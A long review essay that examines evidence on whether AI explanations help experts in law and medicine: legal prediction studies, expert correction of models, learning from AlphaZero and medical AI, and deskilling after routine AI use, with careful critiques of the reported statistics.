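The model did not significantly improve or worsen the students' predictions. Both groups did worse than a program that always answered "violation", which would have been right 60% of the time. The overall accuracy, the correlation and the share of violations together imply that the students predicted a violation in only about a third of cases. Legal education didn't help much either. The students who knew most about the Convention were right 48.3% of the time, slightly less often than the computer scientists.

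Students with the model made 29% more predictions in the same time, a statistically significant difference. They may have worked faster because the model showed them what to look for. They also agreed with each other slightly more, but this is only an advantage if the answers they agreed on were right.

In a separate exercise, 27 law students read the part of the judgment where the Court applies the law and matched it to the model's elements. They agreed 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.574. The task was easier because they had more thorough training and could see the Court's reasoning. Still, the result suggests that students can apply the model's concepts consistently, and that the difficulty is in reaching legal findings from the facts alone.

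Mumford and colleagues conclude that predicting the verdict requires taking precedents into account as well as the facts. If so, prediction accuracy is a poor measure of any legal aid, because a student could reason well from the facts and still miss an outcome that depended on an earlier judgment.

The experiment tested a structured rationale, not an explanation of a machine's answer. The students knew which conditions should govern the decision, but they didn't see a system's decision on the case or which conditions it had classed as unmet. The results therefore can't show whether an explanation would help them recognise a wrong prediction. They do cast doubt on the assumption that people who know the right conditions will decide better, at least when they have only the facts to work with.

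### Recent trials of AI in legal work

Several recent trials measure whether AI helps with legal work, but they don't isolate the effect of explanations. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed six tasks using Vincent AI (which bases its answers on legal sources), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), productivity rose by 38% to 140% across five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many invented facts and citations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more.

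The comparison can't show whether seeing the sources accounts for Vincent AI's better record. The two tools use different underlying models, and only Vincent AI retrieves sources, which can improve an answer even if the lawyer never looks at a citation. As with the dermatology program CORA, measuring the value of the citations would require a group that saw the same answers without them.

In another trial, at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of their work or only for final editing, according to Midwest Frontier AI. This comparison can inform how to organise the work, but it doesn't show whether an explanation improves it.

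Trials with judges also don't show whether a different explanation would have helped them use the advice better. The Public Safety Assessment is a score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Nielsen and colleagues describe two randomised trials, in Wisconsin and Iowa, that compared decisions made with and without the score. It had little effect on judges in Wisconsin, according to preliminary results, and moved decisions in Iowa towards both more lenient and harsher conditions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who received the score's recommendations in one experiment followed them 70% of the time.

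In a student thesis by Koghee, law students changed how a legal research tool retrieved its sources and saw how its answers changed. In interviews before and after, they described their trust as better calibrated and showed more interest in checking the output. These self-reports can't establish that the students would catch more errors.

Apart from the pilot with two editors, no known trial has given practising lawyers or judges the same AI answers with different explanations, sources or stated reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has a suitable design for one. It used logic questions from the American law school admission test and gave everyone ChatGPT-5's answers. One group saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation by a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability of each option. The questions test reasoning,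 not knowledge of law, and each has one correct answer. A version for practising lawyers would need real legal problems, and other lawyers to mark the reasoning without knowing which explanation each participant had seen.

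## Whether experts' corrections improve the system

In the trials of diagnosis and legal work, the software stayed the same whatever its users thought of it. To repair a system, someone has to carry an expert's observation back into it. The loop has four steps:

1. The system gives an output and its reasons.
2. The expert finds a fault in the reasons.
3. The correction changes the system's rules, its training data, the inputs it may use or the way it trains.
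4. Someone tests the changed system, preferably on cases that played no part in the correction.

The tailored retraining in the welfare and fair-trial experiments follows this loop, except that test cases rather than explanations reveal the fault. Most research on expert corrections focuses on the third step. The fourth step is harder than it looks, because the test cases often come from the same data that caused the fault.

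### Tracing a mistake to a rule

Experts can most easily use explanations to correct a system when it consists of rules. Randall Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes how a physician could use TEIRESIAS to correct MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised on infections. Suppose the physician thinks MYCIN has missed an organism. TEIRESIAS uses the record of the consultation to show which rules could have pointed to that organism and which condition stopped each from applying. The physician might find that a rule has a wrong condition or that no rule covers this kind of patient. She types the correction in English. TEIRESIAS translates it into code, then prints the translation back in English for her to check.

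TEIRESIAS also compared a new rule with the existing ones. If most rules that mentioned the site of a culture also mentioned how the organism had entered the body, but the new rule did not, the program pointed this out and offered to add the condition. It then reran the consultation to check whether the conclusion had changed.

Because MYCIN ran the same rules that it displayed, a physician could correct the system by editing the rule on the screen. A SHAP chart can't be used this way, since changing a bar on the chart would not change the model. But rerunning one consultation is a weak test of a correction. MYCIN combined the evidence from every rule that applied, so a rule change could also alter its conclusions about other patients.

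### Arguing about a misjudged case

Experts often find it easier to explain one case than to write a general rule. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2005) based a learning method on this, described in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, and first tried it on the welfare-benefit data. Their program learns if-then rules from past cases and picks a case that its rules get wrong. The expert then explains the correct answer, for example that an applicant should be refused because she paid contributions in only three of the last five years.

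The program attaches this argument to the case and relearns its rules, now requiring any rule that covers this applicant to use the expert's reason. The rule can include other conditions if the data support them, so the expert doesn't have to state the whole rule.

This suits the welfare data, where a program can be highly accurate without using contributions at all and a single argument can direct it to them. In that first trial, the distance threshold was still slightly wrong after the expert's six explanations. This is typical of the method, because an expert can name the condition that matters, but the program has to find the exact number in the data.

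Experts' arguments can also be too broad. For example, an expert might say that an in-patient's spouse does not qualify because she lives 70 miles away. A rule based only on distance would then also exclude the spouses of out-patients, who qualify because they live that far away. Later versions of the method search for such counterexamples and show them to the expert, who can then narrow the argument.

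### Editing a readable model

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, a fault that only someone with medical knowledge would recognise.

In the records, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals considered them high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send such patients home would withhold the treatment that had kept them alive.

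Caruana and colleagues could see the problem because their model adds up separate contributions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The full model also has terms for some pairs of inputs. A physician can inspect and change each curve. Suppose a patient's other terms add to −2.0, a risk of about 12%. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers that risk to about 8%, and setting the term to zero restores it to about 12%. If the physician thinks asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, she can set the term to +0.3, which raises the risk to about 15%.

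Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe than editing the finished model. Other inputs that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could pick up the same misleading pattern, which would be harder to spot there. Editing leaves the other curves unchanged.

The usual accuracy test can't confirm that the edit improves the model. The test patients come from the same hospitals, where intensive care also protected people with asthma, so the edited model will tend to predict their deaths less accurately than the original. A fair test would measure what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care, which no hospital could ethically do. The case for the edit therefore depends on the physician's knowledge of how the data arose, and a developer who accepted only changes that raised the test score would reject the edit.

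### Penalising wrong reasons during training

A neural network has no curve for each input that an expert could redraw, but developers can build the expert's objection into its training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. During training, a network adjusts its internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

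L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log(pₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log(pₙₖ))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part penalises wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if category k is correct for case n and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the network gives that category. The penalty is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability.

The second part penalises wrong reasons. The expert sets Aₙ_d to 1 if input d should not matter in case n, and to 0 otherwise. For a photograph of a mole with a ruler next to it, the expert might mark every pixel of the ruler. The derivative measures how strongly the network's log probabilities respond to a tiny change in input d. Only responses to marked inputs add to the loss. The number λ₁ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers.

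The third part penalises large values of the network's parameters θᵢ. This is a standard precaution against fitting accidental details of the training data, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second part of the loss can change what a network learns. Suppose two simple classifiers each give a melanoma the correct label with a probability of 0.9. The first part of the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, for both. One classifier ignores the ruler. In the other, the ruler has a weight of 2 in the formula for the log-odds, so the derivative is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2 = −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If λ₁ is 0.1, relying on the ruler adds 0.256 to the loss. Training with this loss therefore strongly favours the classifier that ignores the ruler, whereas training that compared only answers would not distinguish between them.

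Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) added a scientist to this process in *Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons*. In this approach, called explanatory interactive learning, the system shows its prediction and explanation, and the person corrects either or both before training continues. Their network had to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves in laboratory images. Its explanations showed that it was partly relying on the material around the leaves. Plant experts could see that this material had nothing to do with the disease, and marking the background as irrelevant shifted the network's explanations to the leaf tissue.

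The shift in the explanations is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training directly rewarded it. The derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so a network's explanation might not highlight the ruler or background even though removing them completely would change its answer. Researchers can check for this by editing the images or testing the network on leaves photographed elsewhere.

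This kind of feedback also can't repair every fault, because it specifies which inputs a network should ignore but not how it should use the others. The welfare networks correctly used age but set the limit in the wrong place, so an expert would have had nothing to mark as irrelevant. Moving the limit to 60 and 65 would have required tailored cases or an explicit rule.

### Therapists and a model of rehabilitation exercises

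Few studies have measured both how much a system helps experts and how much their feedback improves it. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) measured both in *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*. Their system assesses how well stroke patients perform exercises. It shows therapists which features of a patient's movement mattered most, such as how far the arm rose or whether the patient leaned to compensate. Therapists can then say which features should count.

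After tuning with the therapists' feedback, the model's average F1 score rose from 0.8377 to 0.9116. The therapists agreed more about their assessments when they saw the system's analysis (average F1 score of 0.71) than when they used a traditional system without it (0.66). Both differences were statistically significant.

Seeing the analysis increased the therapists' agreement, and their feedback improved the model, but the figures don't show that therapists assess patients better with the tuned model than with the original. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since an analysis could lead several therapists to the same mistake. No laboratory test measures the quality of a movement, so the model's score also depends on therapists' judgments. That score may have risen partly because the model learned to assess patients as these therapists do, which is still useful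 in a tool meant to assist them.

### Healthcare experts who changed the training data

Correcting a model's reasons one case at a time is slow. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let healthcare experts correct the training data as a whole. The model predicted diabetes from eight measurements, including glucose and body mass index, with 80% accuracy on test patients. The records covered 768 Pima Indian women and contained many suspicious zeros and extreme values.

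Seventy healthcare workers and trainees had 15 minutes to raise a model's accuracy. They could drop a measurement, exclude patients above or below a chosen limit, or let the software apply automatic corrections. After each change, the software retrained the model and showed its new accuracy. One group saw explanations of the training data, such as the distribution of each measurement and a score for data quality. Another saw explanations of the model, namely SHAP scores and simple decision rules. A third group saw both kinds of explanation.

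| Explanations shown | Experts | Raised accuracy above 80% | Manual attempts that succeeded | Automatic attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25 | 59.25% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 27 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 88.8% | 75% | 59% |

Two of the percentages don't fit the sizes of their groups. Sixteen people out of 27 is 59.25%, and 10 out of 25 is 40%, but each percentage is given for the other group, so either the percentages or the group sizes have been swapped. The success rates of individual attempts suggest that the group with explanations of the data did better than the group with explanations of the model, although their final accuracy did not differ significantly. Whichever figures were swapped, 42 of the 70 experts raised the accuracy.

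The group that saw both explanations did significantly better than either of the others, but it may have lost more of its members. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to the groups and excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or the questions. If each group started with about 31 people, this group lost about 13 and the other two lost about four and six. Its remaining members reported a heavier workload than the other groups did, so those who struggled most may have dropped out.

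A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is that the experts could try as many changes as they liked, saw the test score after each one, and were told to keep the best. Someone who made random changes to the data, each with an even chance of raising the score, would raise it at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Comparing the three groups is still informative because they all worked in the same way. But to know whether the models had really improved, the researchers would have needed to test them on another set of patients and keep those scores hidden from everyone until the end.

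Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, randomly assigned 74 healthcare experts to manual or automatic correction of a similar diabetes model and gave them ten minutes. With manual control, 31 of 37 people (84%) beat the model's original accuracy, compared with 25 of 37 (67%) who could only choose among automatic corrections. That difference could be due to chance. The final accuracies are stronger evidence for manual control. The reported test statistic implies a 77% chance that a randomly chosen person with manual control achieved higher accuracy than a randomly chosen person from the other group, counting ties as half.

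Accuracy may have been an unfair measure of the automatic corrections. The data contained many more women without diabetes than with it, and one common correction adds artificial records to balance the two groups. A model trained on balanced data tends to detect more patients with diabetes but also to raise more false alarms. Its overall accuracy can therefore fall even as it becomes more useful for screening, and an expert concerned about missed diagnoses might prefer it.

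*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 35 healthcare experts tried to correct a shortage of certain patients in the training data of a different diabetes model. The model was 93% accurate and had been trained on records from a dataset of 4,303 patients. The experts looked for groups with too few patients, had a program generate artificial patients to fill the gaps, and removed or edited any that looked implausible. Such programs can produce, for example, an obese patient with a body mass index below 18, or one with a very low index and very high blood pressure.

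Twenty-four of the 35 experts raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and the other 11 left it unchanged. An automatic method that generated patients without any expert reached 93.8%. The paper reports that the experts' average was 1.3 points higher, but this appears to count only the 24 who improved the model, who averaged about 95.1%. Including the other 11 lowers the average to about 94.4%, 0.6 points above the automatic method. The paper's significance tests also fit the smaller figure. Almost a third of the experts ended with a less accurate model than the automatic method's.

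Medical knowledge probably contributed to the gain. The experts who raised the accuracy had edited the artificial patients' diagnostic measurements over 28% more than those who didn't, though both groups made a similar number of edits overall. But accuracy did not differ significantly between physicians, nurses and other healthcare workers, or between more and less experienced participants. No group without medical training did the same task, so some of the gain may have come from careful checking that anyone could do.

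The experts also made the data more balanced. One measure of this was the representation rate, which is a group's size divided by the size of the largest group. If a dataset has 1,000 younger patients and 200 older ones, the rate for older patients is 0.2, and adding 300 artificial older patients raises it to 0.5. In the study, the rate rose by about 4% on average, and physicians improved it more than the others did.

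However, artificial patients count towards the representation rate whether or not they resemble real ones. Some participants generated more than 50,000 of them. When experts requested more new patients for a group than the data contained, the original model was much less accurate on the generated patients, which included many abnormal records. To show that the correction helped underrepresented patients, the study would have to report the model's accuracy on real patients from those groups before and after the correction, not just a higher representation rate and overall accuracy.

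The effects on the experts themselves varied. In the 2024 study, trust and understanding did not differ between the groups. In the comparison of manual and automatic control, neither group's trust changed significantly, and participants who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the model significantly more. In the debiasing study, trust rose by about 7%. None of the three studies asked participants to assess patients with the corrected model, so it is unknown whether the corrections would lead to better diagnoses.

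### Lawyers' knowledge as training material

In law, experts have mostly supplied knowledge in advance instead of correcting a system while using it. The fullest example is *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), which represents Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, as an explicit model. The model matched the European Court of Human Rights' decisions in 97% of test cases. Machine-learning systems for the Convention usually have a reported accuracy of 70% to 85%.

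The comparison is not quite fair, because models of this kind need somebody to identify the relevant findings in each case. Mumford and colleagues report an early attempt to automate that step, in which a logical model's accuracy fell from over 90% to below 70% when a program identified the findings instead of people.

The Liverpool exercise in which 27 law students matched judgments to the elements of an expert-built model was meant to improve that step. Sixteen of the students had studied the Convention. The students trained for two hours and worked for two hours a day over four days, stopping every hour to discuss difficulties. Their annotations were then used to train a language model to recognise the elements in a text. Once it has done so, the rules of the expert-built model determine the outcome.

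A lawyer can correct such a system by changing a finding when the system has misread the text, or by changing a rule when it has combined correct findings wrongly. Mumford and colleagues say that preliminary results suggest better performance, especially where training data is scarce.

The students' high agreement does not guarantee that the annotations are correct, because no legal expert produced a reference set to compare them with. The spreadsheets also contained errors and inconsistencies that needed a lot of cleanup. A system that has learned to find the elements in the Court's reasoning may also do worse with the facts alone, which are all a lawyer has before the Court decides.

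Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, used lawyers' reasons more directly. Legal experts marked potentially unfair clauses in the terms of service of 100 online platforms and wrote out the possible reasons for unfairness, such as that a company may close an account without stating any grounds. The researchers stored these reasons in a neural network's memory. For each clause, the network scores how well each stored reason matches and uses the best matches to help classify the clause as fair or unfair.

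In one version, the network had the list of reasons but had to work out for itself which applied to which clause. In another, the training data also linked each unfair clause to the experts' reasons for it. For each pair of a correct reason and an incorrect one, training added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, γ − s₊ + s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the correct reason, s₋ the score of the incorrect one, and γ the required gap between them, which the researchers set at 0.5. If the correct reason scores 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.4, the penalty is 0.3. If they score 0.9 and 0.2, the gap is large enough that there is no penalty. This loss encourages reasons that an expert has endorsed, whereas Ross and colleagues' loss discourages reasons that an expert has rejected.

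The table gives F1 scores for detecting unfair clauses.

| Type of clause | Best system without reasons | With a list of reasons | With reasons linked to clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory arbitration | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.526 |
| Changes to the contract by the company | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Removal of users' content | 0.584 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Limits on liability | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
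| Termination by the company | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.666 |

The reasons helped a great deal with arbitration clauses, which had only 106 examples. This fits the idea that expert knowledge helps most where data is scarce, but with so few examples the size of the gain is uncertain. The gains for other types of clause were small or absent. Most of the improvement came from giving the network the list of reasons. Linking reasons to individual clauses took much more work and added at most about 0.02.

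With large language models, experts can write their knowledge into the prompt, and it takes effect without any training. In *Investigating Expert-Based Prompt Engineering for Legal Entailment Tasks*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegien (2026) used legal experts' knowledge to design five additions to a prompt for legal entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a legal text. The additions were legal guidelines, a worked example, dictionary definitions, a structured representation of the relevant articles, and instructions to reason as law schools teach, from the issue through the rule and its application to a conclusion.

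Smaller models did better on average with more of the experts' additions, but for a given model and sub-task, a subset usually worked better than all of them. Even the most advanced reasoning model that Steging and colleagues tested improved on average with a selection of the additions, which suggests that expert guidance can help strong models as well as weak ones.

However, five additions can be combined in 32 ways, and the best of 32 prompts will look good partly by luck. A law firm that chose its prompt this way should test it on new questions. The experiment also varied the prompts' content but not their authors, so it can't show how much of the benefit required a lawyer.

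### How corrections can fail

Experts' corrections can harm a system as well as improve it. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a user who excludes patients over 80 from the training data. If few of the test patients are that old, the accuracy shown on the screen might not fall and could even rise. The model would then give advice about patients over 80 without having been trained on any.

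Experts are aware of this danger. In interviews that accompanied the 2024 study, most of the participants who had seen only explanations of the model worried that wrong changes would lead to poor predictions. In the comparison of manual and automatic control, some participants did make the model worse, which made them sceptical. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that experts' changes can introduce bias or fit the model too closely to its data. They recommend three sensible precautions, which their study did not test: letting users undo changes, having a group of colleagues approve them, and involving AI specialists.

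Experts disagree, so approval by colleagues would not settle every question. One nurse in the 2024 interviews said that some specialists might consider insulin an important predictor of diabetes, but nurses did not. If one group removes a measurement and another restores it, the model depends on who corrected it last. A hospital would need to decide whose corrections count and keep a record of them.

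A correction that is right today may also become wrong later, particularly in law, where courts change their interpretations. Collenette and colleagues cite JURI Says, a program that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Its developers originally reported accuracy in the usual range of 70% to 85%, but by 2022 its overall accuracy on new cases was 59.1%. Monthly accuracy varied widely, from 87.2% in January 2021 to 48.9% that November. A lawyer can find and update an explicit rule when the law changes, but a correction that exists only as thousands of adjusted numbers in a network is much harder to revise.

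Improving a system's reasons also does not necessarily improve its decisions. In the study of unfair clauses, linking reasons to clauses greatly improved the reasons given for clauses that let the company change the contract. When the network used its stored reasons, the reason it ranked first was correct 85.0% of the time, up from 21.0% with the list alone. Yet its F1 score for detecting these clauses went from 0.670 to 0.665. The improvement in reasons is also less impressive than it looks, because always naming the most common reason would have been correct for 83.7% of the unfair clauses.

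For termination clauses, the network with only the list retrieved none of the stored reasons, by the researchers' own measure, but it still detected unfair clauses better than the systems without a memory. Its advantage may have come from the network's design rather than the lawyers' knowledge. When training linked the reasons to the clauses, the network retrieved them almost every time, but its F1 score rose by only 0.002. A lawyer comparing the two versions would see no reasons from the first and a reason for nearly every clause from the second, and could easily conclude that the second was much better at finding unfair terms.

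## What experts learn from explanations

An explanation can help an expert with the case on her screen without teaching her anything she can use on later cases. Suppose a heat map leads a radiologist to a faint shadow she had overlooked. She has learned from it only if she can spot similar shadows a month later without the AI. The diagnostic experiments measured accuracy only while the AI was present, so their results don't show whether the experts learned anything.

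### Testing for a lasting gain

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a suitable test for people who use AI to check online claims, and the same test works for diagnosis. People practise with the AI, and after a delay they judge new cases without it. The cases have to be new because a familiar one tests memory. The test also needs a comparison group:

effect of practising with AI = average later score after AI practice − average later score after the alternative

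Whether practising with AI seems to help trainees depends on what it is compared with. Suppose trainees who practised with AI score 75% a month later, trainees who practised without it score 78%, and trainees who didn't practise at all score 70%. Practising with AI is five points better than not practising, but three points worse than ordinary practice, so a hospital that replaced ordinary practice with AI practice would end up with weaker doctors.

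A drop in experts' scores when the AI is switched off does not by itself show that they have lost skill. A radiologist who scores 85% with the software and 75% without it may have scored 75% before she started using it.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

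AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The network turns each position along a line into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high as a worse line at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

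The plus sign marks AlphaZero's preferred plan, and the minus sign marks the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. Each v is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the worse plan doesn't. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. One concept was roughly regrouping pieces across the whole board when most players would keep attacking.

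Two filters left fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and apply to other positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. The second compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were not clearly specific to AlphaZero.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles built on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help. Nobody named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had only examples to learn from.

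| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The participants' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Those rises and falls can't produce a standard error below about 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

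It is also unclear what the players learned. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong are less prone to it. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they checked that random positions from AlphaZero's games worked less well than positions chosen for the concept. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

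### Why chess is easier than law or medicine

A chess program can evaluate an unfamiliar idea within seconds, and a player can try it against an opponent the same day. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results, show whether someone's play has improved. Centuries of recorded games also give researchers a fair idea of what players already know.

Physicians often wait much longer to find out whether they were right, and lawyers may never find out. In the lung cancer experiments described below, the researchers counted a nodule as benign only if it had not changed significantly in three years.

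Learning from a model is dangerous when feedback is slow. A dermatologist who learns a false pattern from a classifier may apply it to hundreds of patients before anyone notices, whereas a player who tries an unsound idea from AlphaZero finds out by losing a game.

### Medical trainees who learned with AI

*Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of explanations on learning most directly. Radiologists outlined brain tumours on scans with help from either a good or a poor system, with or without explanations. They learned more from the systems with explanations. The explanations also prevented "false learning", in which a person picks up a mistake from bad advice, and radiologists could learn from the poor system's errors. The published total of 690 is the number of scans, so it gives little indication of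 how many radiologists took part.

In the largest recent experiments, reported in *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. Everyone attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. In one group's workshop, an AI system outlined each nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as volume and location. Another group's workshop left out the features. A third group had an ordinary workshop but used the full AI system on the first 15 of their 30 test cases. The table shows accuracy on cases that trainees judged without AI.

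| AI assistance | Accuracy afterwards | Comparison group | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the workshop, with features | 71.0% | 67.8% | 3.2 (0.2 to 6.3) |
| In the workshop, without features | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.6) |
| On the first 15 test cases, with features | 87.7% | 77.8% | 9.9 (6.0 to 13.8) |

The first row comes from one experiment and covers all 30 cases. The other two rows come from a second experiment and cover only the last 15, which probably explains why the comparison groups differ by ten points.

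If the listed features count as an explanation, the experiments give little sign that explanations helped. He and colleagues write that the training effect was smaller without the features, but accuracy rose by 4.7 points without them and 3.2 with them. A score that weights each answer by the trainee's confidence rose less without the features (12.8 points compared with 20.5), but across half as many cases. No experiment randomly assigned trainees to workshops with and without features, so the two can't be compared fairly. One result hints that the features helped. Trainees' confidence matched their accuracy better after the workshop that included the features, but after the workshop without them, the match was no better than the comparison group's.

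The 9.9-point gain is impressive because the comparison group had practised on the same 15 cases. However, that group apparently got no feedback on its answers, while the AI gave the others a second opinion that was usually right. In a real hospital, a supervisor would correct the trainee, so the AI's advantage might be smaller. The test also came soon after the training, so it doesn't show what the trainees would remember months later. The gain in the first row came from fewer false alarms. Trainees who had used the AI recognised 74.7% of the cancers, compared with 78.8% in the comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real.

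Smaller studies, which also test AI assistance as a whole, have mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes two with medical students. In one, students who trained with AI became significantly better at identifying hip fractures. In the other, students learning to read chest X-rays did no better with AI than without it. The hip fracture students trained on 100 cases and the chest X-ray students on only 15, and the chest X-ray system was less accurate. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

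*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports a pilot with four rounds of training and examination. Participants who learned with AI detected 68% to 72% of clefts, compared with 55% to 63% for those who learned without it. The same 200 cases came up in every round, so some of the advantage could come from remembering particular images.

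### Lawyers tested without the AI

There seems to be no published trial in which lawyers or law students learned from AI explanations and were then tested without them. Two recent trials are similar, but they test AI assistance in general, not explanations specifically.

In the University of Minnesota trial mentioned earlier, one group of law students used AI to summarise a set of legal materials. All the students then applied the materials to a client's problem without AI. *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers' account in National Law Review, reports that the students who had used AI did better on this second task, though the researchers had expected they might do worse. The second task built on the first, and the researchers attribute the gain to better groundwork. The students might have had no advantage with a new client and new materials.

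The other trial is much closer to the test that Trattner describes. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting tool and followed them for three months. The trial began with 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and 91 finished, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts throughout. At the end, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better if they had been using the tool, but junior lawyers on average did not, and their results varied more.

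The experienced lawyers' advantage was 0.45 standard deviations, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The evidence on juniors is much weaker because only 24 of them did the final review, and only seven of those had worked without the tool. The trial could easily have missed a real gain or loss. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. Still, the juniors' drafts had improved with the tool while their unaided reviewing apparently had not, and an employer who saw only the drafts would not know that. Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

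### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that experts can lose skill. In a colonoscopy, a physician uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland began routinely using AI to detect these growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies that physicians performed without AI before and after that change.

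The share of these colonoscopies in which physicians found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This study tested AI assistance without explanations, so it can't show whether physicians would have kept more of their skill if the software had given reasons.

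The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. Nobody randomly assigned centres to adopt AI, and Trattner points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period. If the centres had become busier, physicians might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Romańczyk suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause, but called the result a surprise, according to Fortune (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings reassuring.

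Randomised experiments outside medicine make a loss of skill more believable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading tasks did worse and gave up more often once they lost it than people who had never had it. But these people were not experts, and a drop straight after a short session may not last.

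### Whether explanations protect skill

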